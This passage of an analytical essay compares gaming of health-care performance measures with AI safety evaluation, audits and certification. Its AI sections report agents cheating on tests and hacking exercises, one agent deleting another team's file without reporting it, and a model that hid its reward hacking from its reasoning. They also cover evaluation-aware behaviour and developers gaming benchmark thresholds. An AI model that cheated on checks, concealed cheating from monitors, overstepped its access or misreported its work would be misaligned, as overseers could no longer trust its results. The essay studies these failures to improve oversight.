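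Two of the benchmarks Ren and colleagues examined measured "alignment" by how much people, or a language model standing in for them, liked a model's answers. Scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, had a 78.7 per cent correlation with general ability, and scores on Chatbot Arena had a 62.1 per cent correlation. The correlations with the amount of computing used in training were almost the same. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40 per cent as low, and note that the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other.

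That last comparison makes their case look slightly stronger than it is. A score that captures 71 per cent of the variation in 12 tests will typically have a correlation of about 84 per cent with each of them, which is a fairer figure to compare MT-Bench and Arena with. By that standard, MT-Bench was nearly a capability test, while Arena also measured something else. That may be voters' taste in style, given how Meta's experimental Llama 4 performed there.

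The results are also dated, since the models are from 2024 or earlier and an evaluator today would not choose either benchmark to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks. The method is still useful because it addresses the same problem that researchers faced with readmissions. Rates had fallen at exempt hospitals too, so a fall at a penalised hospital did not show that the penalty worked. Similarly, if safety scores rise for every larger model, a higher score for a new model does not show that its developer did any safety work. An evaluator has to compare the new model with others of similar ability.

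A gain can still be valuable when the correlation is close. If a more capable model gives fewer wrong answers about drug doses, its users are safer. But the same ability may also make the model more helpful to someone planning an attack, and a benchmark that measures only the first effect will be misleading. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because a test that produced random numbers would also have a low correlation.

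### Counting a written policy as safety

Outsiders can score developers' published safety policies by checking what they contain. Such a score resembles a hospital measure that records whether a protocol exists but not whether anyone follows it. Cheng observed, for example, that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of some of its highest-priority goals, contained no goal for alignment. The company would lose credit for this on a checklist, although it does alignment research. It could gain the credit by adding a paragraph, without changing how its models behave.

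If a developer promises in writing to stop a release when a model reaches some level of danger, outsiders can later check whether it stopped and hold it to that promise. The evidence about safety comes from that check, so a certificate for a company's governance processes needs some link to what its models do.

### Comparing the score with a record someone else wrote

In the falls studies, researchers found the missing reports by checking a second source that the provider being measured did not write. Suppose a nursing home reports ten serious falls one year and six the next. If the number of hospital bills for its residents' falls drops from twelve to seven, the residents are probably safer. If the number stays at twelve, the improvement is only on paper. The comparison works best when it matches individual falls, as HHS OIG did, because yearly totals can agree by coincidence when a home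 omits some falls and wrongly reports others.

The second source has to be accurate as well as independent. Billing data exposed the nursing homes' omissions, but they also produced the false reports of harm at Pronovost's hospital. A hospital is unlikely to misidentify a broken hip it treats, but a billing clerk can easily miss that a pressure ulcer was present on arrival. The source also has to cover cases that the provider might move outside the official measure. Sabbatini and colleagues learned more from the same Medicare claims by including the stays that the official measure left out.

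An AI model's actions can be used to check its account of them. By examining the model's solutions as well as its reasoning, Google could tell that the model still cheated but no longer admitted it. The model also wrote the solutions, but any cheating in its code stays in the code. Human reviewers and AI judges both make mistakes in recognising it, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in programming and command-line tasks, which lets software detect automatically when a model takes one. The planted opportunities are only a sample, and a model may find others.

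A developer's account of its own incidents needs a different check. An evaluator could start from break-ins recorded by victims, or from user complaints, and count how many appear in the developer's reports. Internal tests may have no victim to ask, so the evaluator would need the full logs of the model's actions, before the developer had sorted the incidents into categories.

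## Did published measures improve care despite the gaming?

Some of the improvement in published scores was real. The best evidence comes from waiting times in England, where star ratings condensed about 50 targets, including a small set of key ones, into one grade for each health care organisation. Managers whose organisations did badly risked being publicly shamed and sacked. Bevan and Hood call this regime "targets and terror", but they take its successes seriously.

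### Shorter waits in England

In 2002, 23 per cent of patients in hospital emergency departments spent more than four hours there. Between April and June 2004 only 5.3 per cent did, although more people were using the departments. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, also found evidence that patients were more satisfied.

Ambulance response times improved too. Since 1996 the target had been to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some ambulance trusts (the public bodies that run the service) managed only 40 per cent. In 2002–03 the same target became a key part of the star ratings, so missing it now had consequences, and by the end of that year the worst trust was reaching nearly 70 per cent.

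Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not adopt the star ratings, so they provide a comparison group for planned hospital admissions. In March 2003, English hospitals reported that almost nobody had been waiting more than 12 months. The share of the waiting list that had waited that long was 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, and these countries had generally not improved since 2000.

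### What the official figures hid

The number of ambulance calls at each response time normally declines unevenly from six minutes to nine, with no sudden change at eight. Some trusts recorded a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it, which strongly implies that someone had shortened the recorded times of calls that took between eight and nine. Inspectors found evidence of such "corrected" times in a third of ambulance trusts. Trusts also decided which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share they put in that category ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50.

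Emergency departments gamed their targets in more varied ways. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. A separate target required hospitals to find admitted patients a bed within 12 hours, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

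In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96 per cent of patients had spent less than four hours in the emergency department, but in a survey only 77 per cent of patients said they had. Some patients probably misremembered, or started counting earlier than the hospital did. But the survey figure had risen from 69 per cent two years before, and patients' errors can't explain that rise if they were about the same in both years. Patients therefore confirm that waits became shorter, though by less than the official figures indicate.

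Some of the harm fell on patients the targets did not cover. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The ratings also did not measure much of what hospitals do. A study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care.

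### Separating real gains from gaming

Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine. Economists and political scientists have since tried to find out.

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared waits for planned treatment across the UK's countries. They found that targets had shortened waits in England, with no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely watched work or discharged patients in worse health. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, tested for the side effects that critics had predicted from the four-hour target for emergency waits. They found none of them, and they found that waits had improved dramatically.

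*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) found that the four-hour target distorted care but also reduced deaths. Gruber and colleagues measured the target's effects from the crowding of patients just before four hours. They used waits too short or too long for the target to affect to estimate how all waits would have been distributed without it. They compared this estimate with the actual waits to find how many patients had left earlier because of the target, and by how much. They then compared these patients' treatment and survival with what the same method predicted without the target. The target shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes. It also led doctors to order more tests and treatment and to admit more people to hospital, some of them presumably just to meet the target. Deaths among the affected patients fell by about 14 per cent, which Gruber and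 colleagues attribute more to the shorter waits than to the extra admissions.

The exact percentage is uncertain because it depends on how well the missing curve was drawn. But falsified departure times are unlikely to explain the fall in deaths, since altering a record doesn't affect whether a patient survives. The ambulance spike and the four-hour peak look alike on a chart, but the spike came largely from altered records and the peak largely from faster treatment. Crowding at a threshold shows that people responded to it, but further evidence is needed to tell whether they responded honestly.

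Critics of the targets doubted that waits were the right thing to improve. *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (Gubb, 2009) argued that the service's hardest problems were poor communication, leadership and teamwork, and that targets had made them worse. The Health Foundation, a British charity, interviewed more than 40 people with experience of targets and was more favorable. It credits targets with some spectacular improvements, but would use them only for pressing national problems that the health service can influence and measure and has the capacity to act on, and only where a target fits with its other work. Emergency waits met most of these conditions. For an AI target such as "does not deceive its users", measurement would be the hard condition to meet, because an evaluator can't measure deception as directly as a waiting time.

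The English targets also came with money and practical help. *Fact or Fiction?* (Blunt, 2015) points out that the NHS budget was growing quickly and that improvement programmes spread expertise between hospitals. Extra money alone can't explain why England pulled ahead, because budgets were also growing in the rest of the UK. But the targets might have achieved much less without the extra money. By early 2015 the share of patients seen within four hours had dipped below 90 per cent, and the government had suspended the 18-week target for planned treatment.

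### Paying for better scores

The results of pay for performance are weaker. In the Premier demonstration, which began in 2003, Medicare paid bonuses to American hospitals that did best on measures such as giving heart attack patients aspirin on arrival. Lindenauer, Remus and colleagues (2007), in *Public Reporting and Pay for Performance in Hospital Quality Improvement*, compared these hospitals with others that only published their scores. Over two years, the paid hospitals' scores rose by 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points more. But Jha, Joynt and colleagues (2012), in *The Long-Term Effect of Premier Pay for Performance on Patient Outcomes*, found no difference in deaths between the two groups over six years. The paid hospitals presumably did give aspirin to more patients, but most patients were already getting it, so a few points more could not have saved many lives.

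North-west England copied the Premier scheme in 2008 under the name Advancing Quality, and at first it seemed to work better. *Reduced Mortality with Hospital Pay for Performance in England* (Sutton, Nikolova and colleagues, 2012) found that death rates from pneumonia, heart failure and heart attacks fell by 1.3 percentage points more than they would have without the scheme, or about 890 fewer deaths in 18 months. *Long-Term Effect of Hospital Pay for Performance on Mortality in England* (Kristensen, Meacock and colleagues, 2014) followed the same hospitals for longer and found that the rest of the country had caught up. Either the early gain was partly luck, or other hospitals had learned from the scheme.

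The largest experiment was the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which from 2004 made up to a quarter of British family doctors' income depend on their scores on well over a hundred measures. *Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England* (Campbell, Reeves and colleagues, 2009) found that care for asthma and diabetes improved faster at first, but the improvement soon slowed. Aspects of asthma and heart disease care that the scheme did not pay for got worse, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict, and patients saw their usual doctor less often. *Long-term evidence for the effect of pay-for-performance in primary care on mortality in the UK* (Ryan, Krinsky and colleagues, 2016) found no clear effect on deaths from the conditions the scheme covered.

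These results probably differ from the English waiting times in large part because of what was measured. A patient who leaves the emergency department an hour earlier has already received part of the benefit the target was meant to produce. A patient whose doctor ticks off a blood pressure check benefits only if the check leads to treatment that works and that the patient would not otherwise have had. An AI benchmark is usually more like the blood pressure check. A model's score on a set of virology questions matters mainly as evidence of what the model would do for a researcher or a terrorist.

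### Do higher AI scores go with better work?

AI benchmarks rank models in largely similar orders. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared the rankings from each pair of benchmarks that had at least five models in common. The rankings were similar enough for it to combine the benchmarks into a single Epoch Capabilities Index. But benchmarks can produce similar rankings because they all leave out the same things, so this doesn't show that any of them predicts useful work.

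Epoch tested that more directly by giving six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Both were also at or near the top of the index. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models in a later round met the standard for an employee, including the successors to both models, which by then led the index.

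A model that scores 65 per cent can't necessarily do 65 per cent of the job. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who didn't know the subject might have believed it, and checking for such errors takes up part of the time the model saves.

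Their study also contains a real gain that the 65 per cent figure leaves out. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step in their own work. A test that drops each task once models can do it will make progress look slower than it is.

Results on freelance projects provide evidence of progress over time. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an AI system's work with a paid professional's on projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications. When the index came out, the best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects. Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the increase may come from improvements over the same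 period to the software around the models. Still, the work was good enough for a paying client about six times as often, which would be hard to achieve by memorising answers.

So higher benchmark scores have been associated with better work, but an employer cannot tell from a score whether a model can do a particular job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reached a similar view after reviewing the Remote Labor Index and two other benchmarks of office work. They expect progress on these tests to correlate with usefulness, but consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

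Epoch's test can't show how much of the rise in published scores came from gaming. Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train their models to the benchmark, but they also note that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, which would produce a gap even if every developer were honest. Eleven tasks from one research institute are also a small sample of the world's work. And AI has no comparison group like Scotland, because every leading developer has been competing on much the same benchmarks.

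Some scores contain a known amount of error or cheating. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. NIST, the US standards institute, searched the transcripts of earlier agent tests and confirmed cases in which an agent had solved a task by finding information it would not have in a realistic setting. Solving tasks this way raises an agent's score without making the agent more useful to an employer whose problem has no published answer.

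### Do the newest agents really cheat less?

A developer could cite Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* as evidence that safety is improving. Gray Swan, a security company, writes its own tests and keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often of 20 models, at a rate of 0.8 per cent.

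*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

The published figure is an average over scenarios, so a model that cheats a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the others scores 0.8 per cent. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1 per cent, therefore means very little, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8 per cent, is too far above both for the gap to be luck.

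In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported attempted cheating by five models on hacking exercises, according to *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 60 of 475 runs, or 12.6 per cent. The other four models ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. The later Sol model's rate of 1.1 per cent is much lower, but it comes from a different test, so the drop may not reflect progress by OpenAI.

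But the two tests measured different things. In AISI's test, models had to find a hidden piece of text in a simulated computer system, and cheating included searching the internet for a solution or attacking a machine outside the exercise. This task offers many more ways to break the rules than tidying up files does. AISI also used a language model to search for cheating and describes its rates as lower bounds, since this monitor may miss cases. To measure progress, an evaluator would have to run both Sol models on the same private scenarios.

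Gray Swan's results allow a rough comparison of that kind for Google. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs, while the newer Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 per cent and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Flash is Google's name for its faster and cheaper models, though, so some of the difference may come from model size rather than better training.

The low rates are good evidence that the best models avoid certain obvious forms of cheating that many competing models still engage in under test conditions. But even a lower cheating rate on identical scenarios would not show that a model cheats less in actual use, because the scenarios cover only the kinds of cheating that Gray Swan thought to look for. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested.

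### What crowding at a benchmark threshold would look like

An AI certifier would usually have too little data to see anything like the ambulance spike. One ambulance trust answers thousands of calls, while only a few models a year may score near a given threshold. Suppose ten models score within two points of a threshold. Without gaming, about five should fall on each side. Eight or more would fall on the favourable side by chance about 5 per cent of the time, and nine or more about 1 per cent of the time. A researcher looking for evidence of gaming would therefore want to see at least nine on the favourable side.

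It is also unclear which side of the threshold developers would prefer. Under Hassabis's plan, some would rather fall just short of the "Frontier-class" label to avoid the review, but doing so would hurt their prestige. A company that wants to be seen as a rival to OpenAI can't easily sell a model that officially falls short of the frontier. Customers and investors compare models by their scores, and the leaders are often close together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put the top three models on Epoch's index at 166, 164 and 162.

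If some developers raised their scores and others lowered them, the chart could look normal. Three companies might push their models from 69 to 71 to earn the label, while three others held theirs at 69 instead of 71 to escape the review. The number of models on each side of the cutoff would then be the same as before.

A better check would use the agreement between benchmarks to predict a model's score on the official test. If the prediction is 75 and the model scores 69, the certifier has a reason to ask why. One such gap would prove little, because models are genuinely better at some tasks than others. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. It would be harder to excuse a developer whose models repeatedly fell short on only the official test.

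A model could also score just below the threshold because it really had changed. A developer might remove material about hacking from the training data, making the model worse at cyberattacks, as the regulator wanted. As with the four-hour target, the certifier would need to find out whether the model had changed or only its score, for example by testing whether a little extra training restores the ability.

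How developers respond will probably depend on how long the review delays them. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's work test in October, and both had successors by mid-November, so a review of up to 30 days could take up much of a model's time in the lead. If developers must pass the review before they can sell a model, a company with a cheap model near the threshold will have more reason to stay below it. The leading developers won't have that option because their best models are far above any plausible threshold.

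## Did independent data and audits work?

Until April 2018, CMS based nursing homes' staffing stars on nurse staffing numbers that the homes reported and CMS didn't check. The numbers covered the two weeks before an inspection, so a home that guessed the inspection date could bring in extra staff. CMS then began calculating the stars from daily payroll records.

### What the payroll records revealed

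Seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the new method, and the average drop was 12 per cent, according to KFF Health News' *'Like A Ghost Town'*. The gap was widest at for-profit homes, followed by non-profit and then government-run ones, McKnight's reported. Underreporting of falls followed the same order.

The industry objected that comparing homes' self-reported staffing with payroll records was like comparing Fahrenheit with Celsius, because the two methods covered different periods and counted hours differently. The objection about periods was valid. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) reports that payroll records show staffing rising around an inspection and returning to normal afterward. Some homes had therefore reported truthfully on two weeks that were unlike the rest of their year. Payroll records helped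 partly because they are harder to invent than a number on a form and partly because they cover every day. An AI evaluator's honest logs from one scheduled week of testing would also be hard to invent, but they would not show how the system behaves the rest of the time.

The daily records also showed how far staffing fell at weekends. Williams, Zheng and White (2019), in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*, found that it was about 17 per cent lower than on weekdays, and that registered nurse staffing was 38 per cent lower. In a given quarter, about 20 per cent of homes had at least one weekend day with no registered nurse, while 8 per cent had at least one such weekday. Residents still have to eat, wash and take their medicine at weekends, although a trade association official told KFF Health News that homes run fewer activities then and more relatives are around.

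Even with accurate payroll data, the star ratings did not show how low a nursing home's staffing fell on its worst days. Beechtree, a home in Ithaca, New York, had four stars for staffing, and its payroll records roughly matched what it had reported before. But it had one aide for every eight residents on its best-staffed days and one for every 18 on its worst, a difference that an average conceals. CMS also graded homes on a curve, so many kept their stars even though their recorded staffing had fallen.

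### Did staffing rise afterwards?

Registered nurse coverage rose where CMS attached a penalty to a specific failure. In 2018, CMS announced that any nursing home with seven or more days in a quarter without a registered nurse would drop to one star for staffing. The number of homes reporting that many days then fell by 27 per cent. But the number reporting days with some registered nurse time but less than the required eight hours rose by 7 per cent, apparently because some homes did just enough to avoid the penalty.

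The rule still helped residents. *Assessing the impact of enforcement and compliance with minimum staffing standards* (2022) compared homes at risk of the downgrade with other homes, before and after the announcement. Both compliance and total staffing increased, and having a registered nurse present every day improved several aspects of care.

CMS tightened the limit to four days in April 2019 and gave 1,638 homes one star, according to KFF Health News' *Neglect Unchecked*. Most had gone too many days without a registered nurse, and the others had sent no payroll records or records that failed an audit. Without the penalty for missing records, a badly staffed home could have protected its rating by withholding its data, as low-scoring health plans did.

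CMS took longer to act on weekend staffing, which it began publishing in January 2022 and planned to add to the star ratings that July, four years after the payroll records had exposed the gap (CMS, 2022). The official turnover figures, which are built on these records, miss a growing group of short-term workers, according to *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes*. CMS has also repealed a 2024 rule that would have required 3.48 hours of staffing per resident per day and a registered nurse at all hours, even though payroll records would have made that minimum easy to check (Medicare Rights Center, *CMS Rescinds Nursing Home Staffing Requirements*).

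### Checking antipsychotics against insurance claims

A nursing home can leave an antipsychotic off its own assessment form, but the pharmacy will still bill an insurer for it. CMS was due to start using those bills in the published antipsychotic rate on 28 January 2026, three months later than first planned. The new measure combines the homes' forms with Medicare and Medicaid claims and records from private Medicare plans to find prescriptions missing from the forms and to check the schizophrenia diagnoses that exclude residents from the measure.

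CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) calculated in advance that the national rate would rise from 14.64 to 16.98 per cent, an increase of about a sixth, with no additional prescriptions. Good repairs to a measure often make scores worse at first, and a regulator that doesn't say so beforehand may be blamed for a decline in care that didn't happen.

Concealment explains at most part of the increase. The form asks about the previous seven days, so an honest nurse would leave out a drug that the resident took only earlier in the stay. CMS ranks homes against each other and divides them into ten equal groups, so a rise in the national rate doesn't by itself lower a home's star rating. A home that had reported everything should move up as other homes' missing prescriptions appear.

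The outside data also introduced errors. CMS found that it had wrongly counted some residents with a history of schizophrenia, and planned a correction for April 2026, according to WHCA's *CMS Updates Long Stay Antipsychotic Measure Calculation*. It then found that it had wrongly included hospice patients because its hospice data was incomplete. They made up about 2 per cent of the residents counted. AHCA/NCAL's *Hospice Exclusion Correction Announced for the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure* reported that the correction was due in October. An AI certifier that relied on outside records would also need a way to correct them.

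### Auditing a sample of diagnoses

Payroll records and pharmacy bills cover every nursing home, but nobody has a second record of every Medicare Advantage diagnosis, so CMS audits a sample. It picks a plan's contract, samples some of its members, and asks the plan for medical records that support each diagnosis it was paid for. If trained coders find no support for a diagnosis, CMS counts the payment for it as an error.

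CMS can recover only the overpayments it finds in the sample, or it can extrapolate by applying the sample's error rate to the whole contract. Suppose one in ten of a plan's 100,000 members has a false diagnosis that earns the plan an extra $3,600 a year, or $36 million in total. A random sample of 200 members would contain about 20 false diagnoses, so CMS would recover about $72,000 without extrapolating. That is $360 per sampled member, which comes to about $36 million when extrapolated to all 100,000 members.

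A sample can be unrepresentative by chance, so CMS's 2012 method claimed only the lower end of a 99 per cent confidence interval. In this example the standard error is $76 per member, and the lower end is about $163 per member, or $16 million in total. The plan would keep more than half of the money. With a sample of 2,000, CMS could claim about $30 million.

CMS has recovered very little money through its audits. It collected about $14 million from audits of 2007 payments, without extrapolating from the sampled records. In May 2025 it said this was its last significant recovery, although its audits for 2011 to 2013 had found overpayments of 5 to 8 per cent. A 2023 rule would have let it extrapolate for payments from 2018 onwards. CMS also said in 2025 that it would increase its audits from about 60 contracts a year to all of the roughly 550 eligible ones, and its coders from 40 to about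 2,000.

In September 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck down the 2023 rule in a case brought by the insurer Humana, and the government appealed. The judge objected to how CMS had made the rule, so the decision did not settle whether CMS may extrapolate. CMS therefore entered 2026 intending to audit every contract, but without the rule that would have made those audits expensive for the plans.

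### When does an audit deter?

An audit can detect false data or deter people from producing them. In 2002, the Audit Commission, then a public spending watchdog in England, spot-checked waiting-list figures at 41 hospital trusts and found reporting errors at 19. That finding doesn't show how many managers had reported honestly because they feared a check.

For a manager who thinks only about money, the calculation is:

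expected penalty = chance of audit × chance of detection × fine

Gaming pays whenever the gain is larger than the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being audited and the chance that an audit catches the false diagnoses. If the only penalty is returning the money, the expected penalty can never exceed the gain. Suppose CMS audits one contract in ten, catches 80 per cent of false diagnoses, and extrapolates the findings to the whole contract. The plan that gained $36 million expects to repay $2.9 million. To remove the incentive, CMS would have to demand 12.5 times the gain, or 1.25 times if it audited every contract.

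Frequent audits with modest fines are also fairer, because coders make honest mistakes and a fine of 12.5 times the gain could ruin a plan over them. American law allows triple damages for false claims, but only if the government proves that the plan knew its claims were false or was reckless about whether they were true.

The independent audit of US health plans' quality measures probably deters gaming more than the diagnosis audits did, although this judgement is based on the plans' incentives, not on a comparison of plans before and after. Before NCQA, the private accreditor, publishes a plan's scores, a licensed auditor examines the plan's data systems and rereads some of the medical records behind the scores. If the auditor finds a measure materially biased, CMS gives the plan one star for that measure. Every plan knows that an audit is coming, and a lost star can cost it the 5 per cent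 bonus, which may be worth far more than the gain from inflating one measure. However, each plan hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

### What could serve as an AI company's payroll?

Payroll records are fairly trustworthy because a nursing home also needs them to pay its staff. A nurse left off the payroll will complain, and an audit could catch an invented one. AI companies also keep records for their own purposes, and outsiders can produce additional records.

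| Record | What it could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Complete evaluation logs | Whether the developer reported every attempt and classified failures fairly | The developer holds the logs |
| Usage data | Whether the model behaves in ordinary work as it did in tests | Users' privacy limits access |
| Incident reports from third parties | Whether the developer disclosed the harm its models caused | Many internal incidents have no outside victim |
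| Re-runs by the evaluator | Whether the published score holds for the model on sale | The model may recognise the test |
| Computing and spending records | How much work went into safety, and when staff began using a new model | The developer decides what counts as safety work |

Re-runs depend least on the developer's honesty, but they can't show what happened during training or how many variants the developer discarded. An evaluator needs logs for that, preferably ones the developer must hand over as it creates them, before anyone knows which entries will reflect badly on the developer.

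Deterrence should be easier for AI in one respect, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. A certifier could audit all of them, while CMS has to watch about 15,000 nursing homes. Detecting misreporting is the harder part. The European Union's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. If auditors had a one-in-five chance of noticing a misreported test, the expected penalty would be $300 million. A developer that stood to earn more than that by launching on time would still have a financial reason to misreport.

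### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR carried out the most thorough outside check of an AI company's private records so far, at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

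Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version was less firm, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

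The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at that point. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

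METR itself estimated that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

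Anthropic's August statement may even have been correct for the question the company had asked, which was how much faster it worked than it would without AI. METR instead compared the present with the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of about 1.8, so METR's estimate was not far from Anthropic's private one. The more important finding was how much doubt the public wording had left out, which only someone with access to the private report could have discovered.

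On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. METR's publication may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic had already written that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

Readers cannot check most of METR's case. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, details of bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the recent speed-up. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but it does not apply to nursing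 homes, whose weekend staffing records would not help a competitor build a better home.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish, and wants Congress to obtain the full report. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full report might not settle whether its case is stronger. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions.

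The number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company has been. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing. However, the reviewers had seen only the internal version of the report, so they had far less confidential information to reveal.

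Anthropic also controlled what METR could examine. Midway through the investigation, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. Nursing homes get one star if they withhold their payroll data. The computing figures would have been the closest match to that data, because they record what a company spends rather than what it says about its priorities.

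## Did redesigning the measure work?

Audits catch a false record only after someone has written it, and only if the auditor can see the evidence. A regulator can also change what it counts so that there is less to gain from a flattering record. Such changes have had some success in health care, but they all lose information that the old measure contained.

### Dropping the diagnoses that were easiest to inflate

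Between 2024 and 2026, CMS phased in V28, a new formula for paying Medicare Advantage plans. It removed some conditions and limited how much others could add to a payment. Three categories of diabetes now carry the same weight, so a plan no longer earns more by recording that a member's diabetes has complications. CMS also stopped paying plans extra for members with angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. MedPAC found that the plans that coded most heavily had been recording angina 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare did.

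The new formula, V28, roughly halved the gap between the risk scores of people in private plans and those of similar people in traditional Medicare. In 2024 it determined only a third of each payment, but Medicare would still have paid plans $10 billion more that year under the old formula alone (Johnson 2026, *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year*). V28 accounts for only part of the recent improvement, though. When MedPAC lowered its estimate of excess coding for 2025, a little under half of the revision came from V28's measured effect, and most of the rest came from risk scores growing more slowly than MedPAC had expected.

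Much of the gap is in conditions that CMS can't simply drop. Johnson found that, across the ten conditions that had contributed most to the gap, the deleted codes accounted for 30 per cent of the difference in how often plans recorded them. The other 70 per cent remains, mainly in diabetes, heart failure, chronic lung disease and morbid obesity. These illnesses are common and expensive, and a formula that left them out would make the people who have them unprofitable to insure.

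One of these codes can still be worth almost $2,000 a year. In an example from KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), a plan receives $10,943 for a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure, and $12,911 if someone searching his records finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity.

Plans have adapted to earlier reforms. A formula that CMS phased in from 2014 also dropped heavily coded diagnoses, and MedPAC estimates that it reduced excess coding by about 2.5 percentage points. Yet coding grew unusually fast in the first year of that change. *The Game(ing) isn't Over*, by Correa and Patil, reports that the overpayment left after CMS's standard cut rose from about 4 per cent in 2018 and 2019 to about 10 per cent in 2022 and 2023. It also reports that companies already sell training, coding manuals and AI software designed for V28.

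In a further change for 2027, CMS will ignore diagnoses that a plan finds by searching old records unless the plan can link them to a visit. CMS expects this to lower payments by 1.5 per cent. KFF points out that insurers could respond by putting more effort into linking diagnoses to visits.

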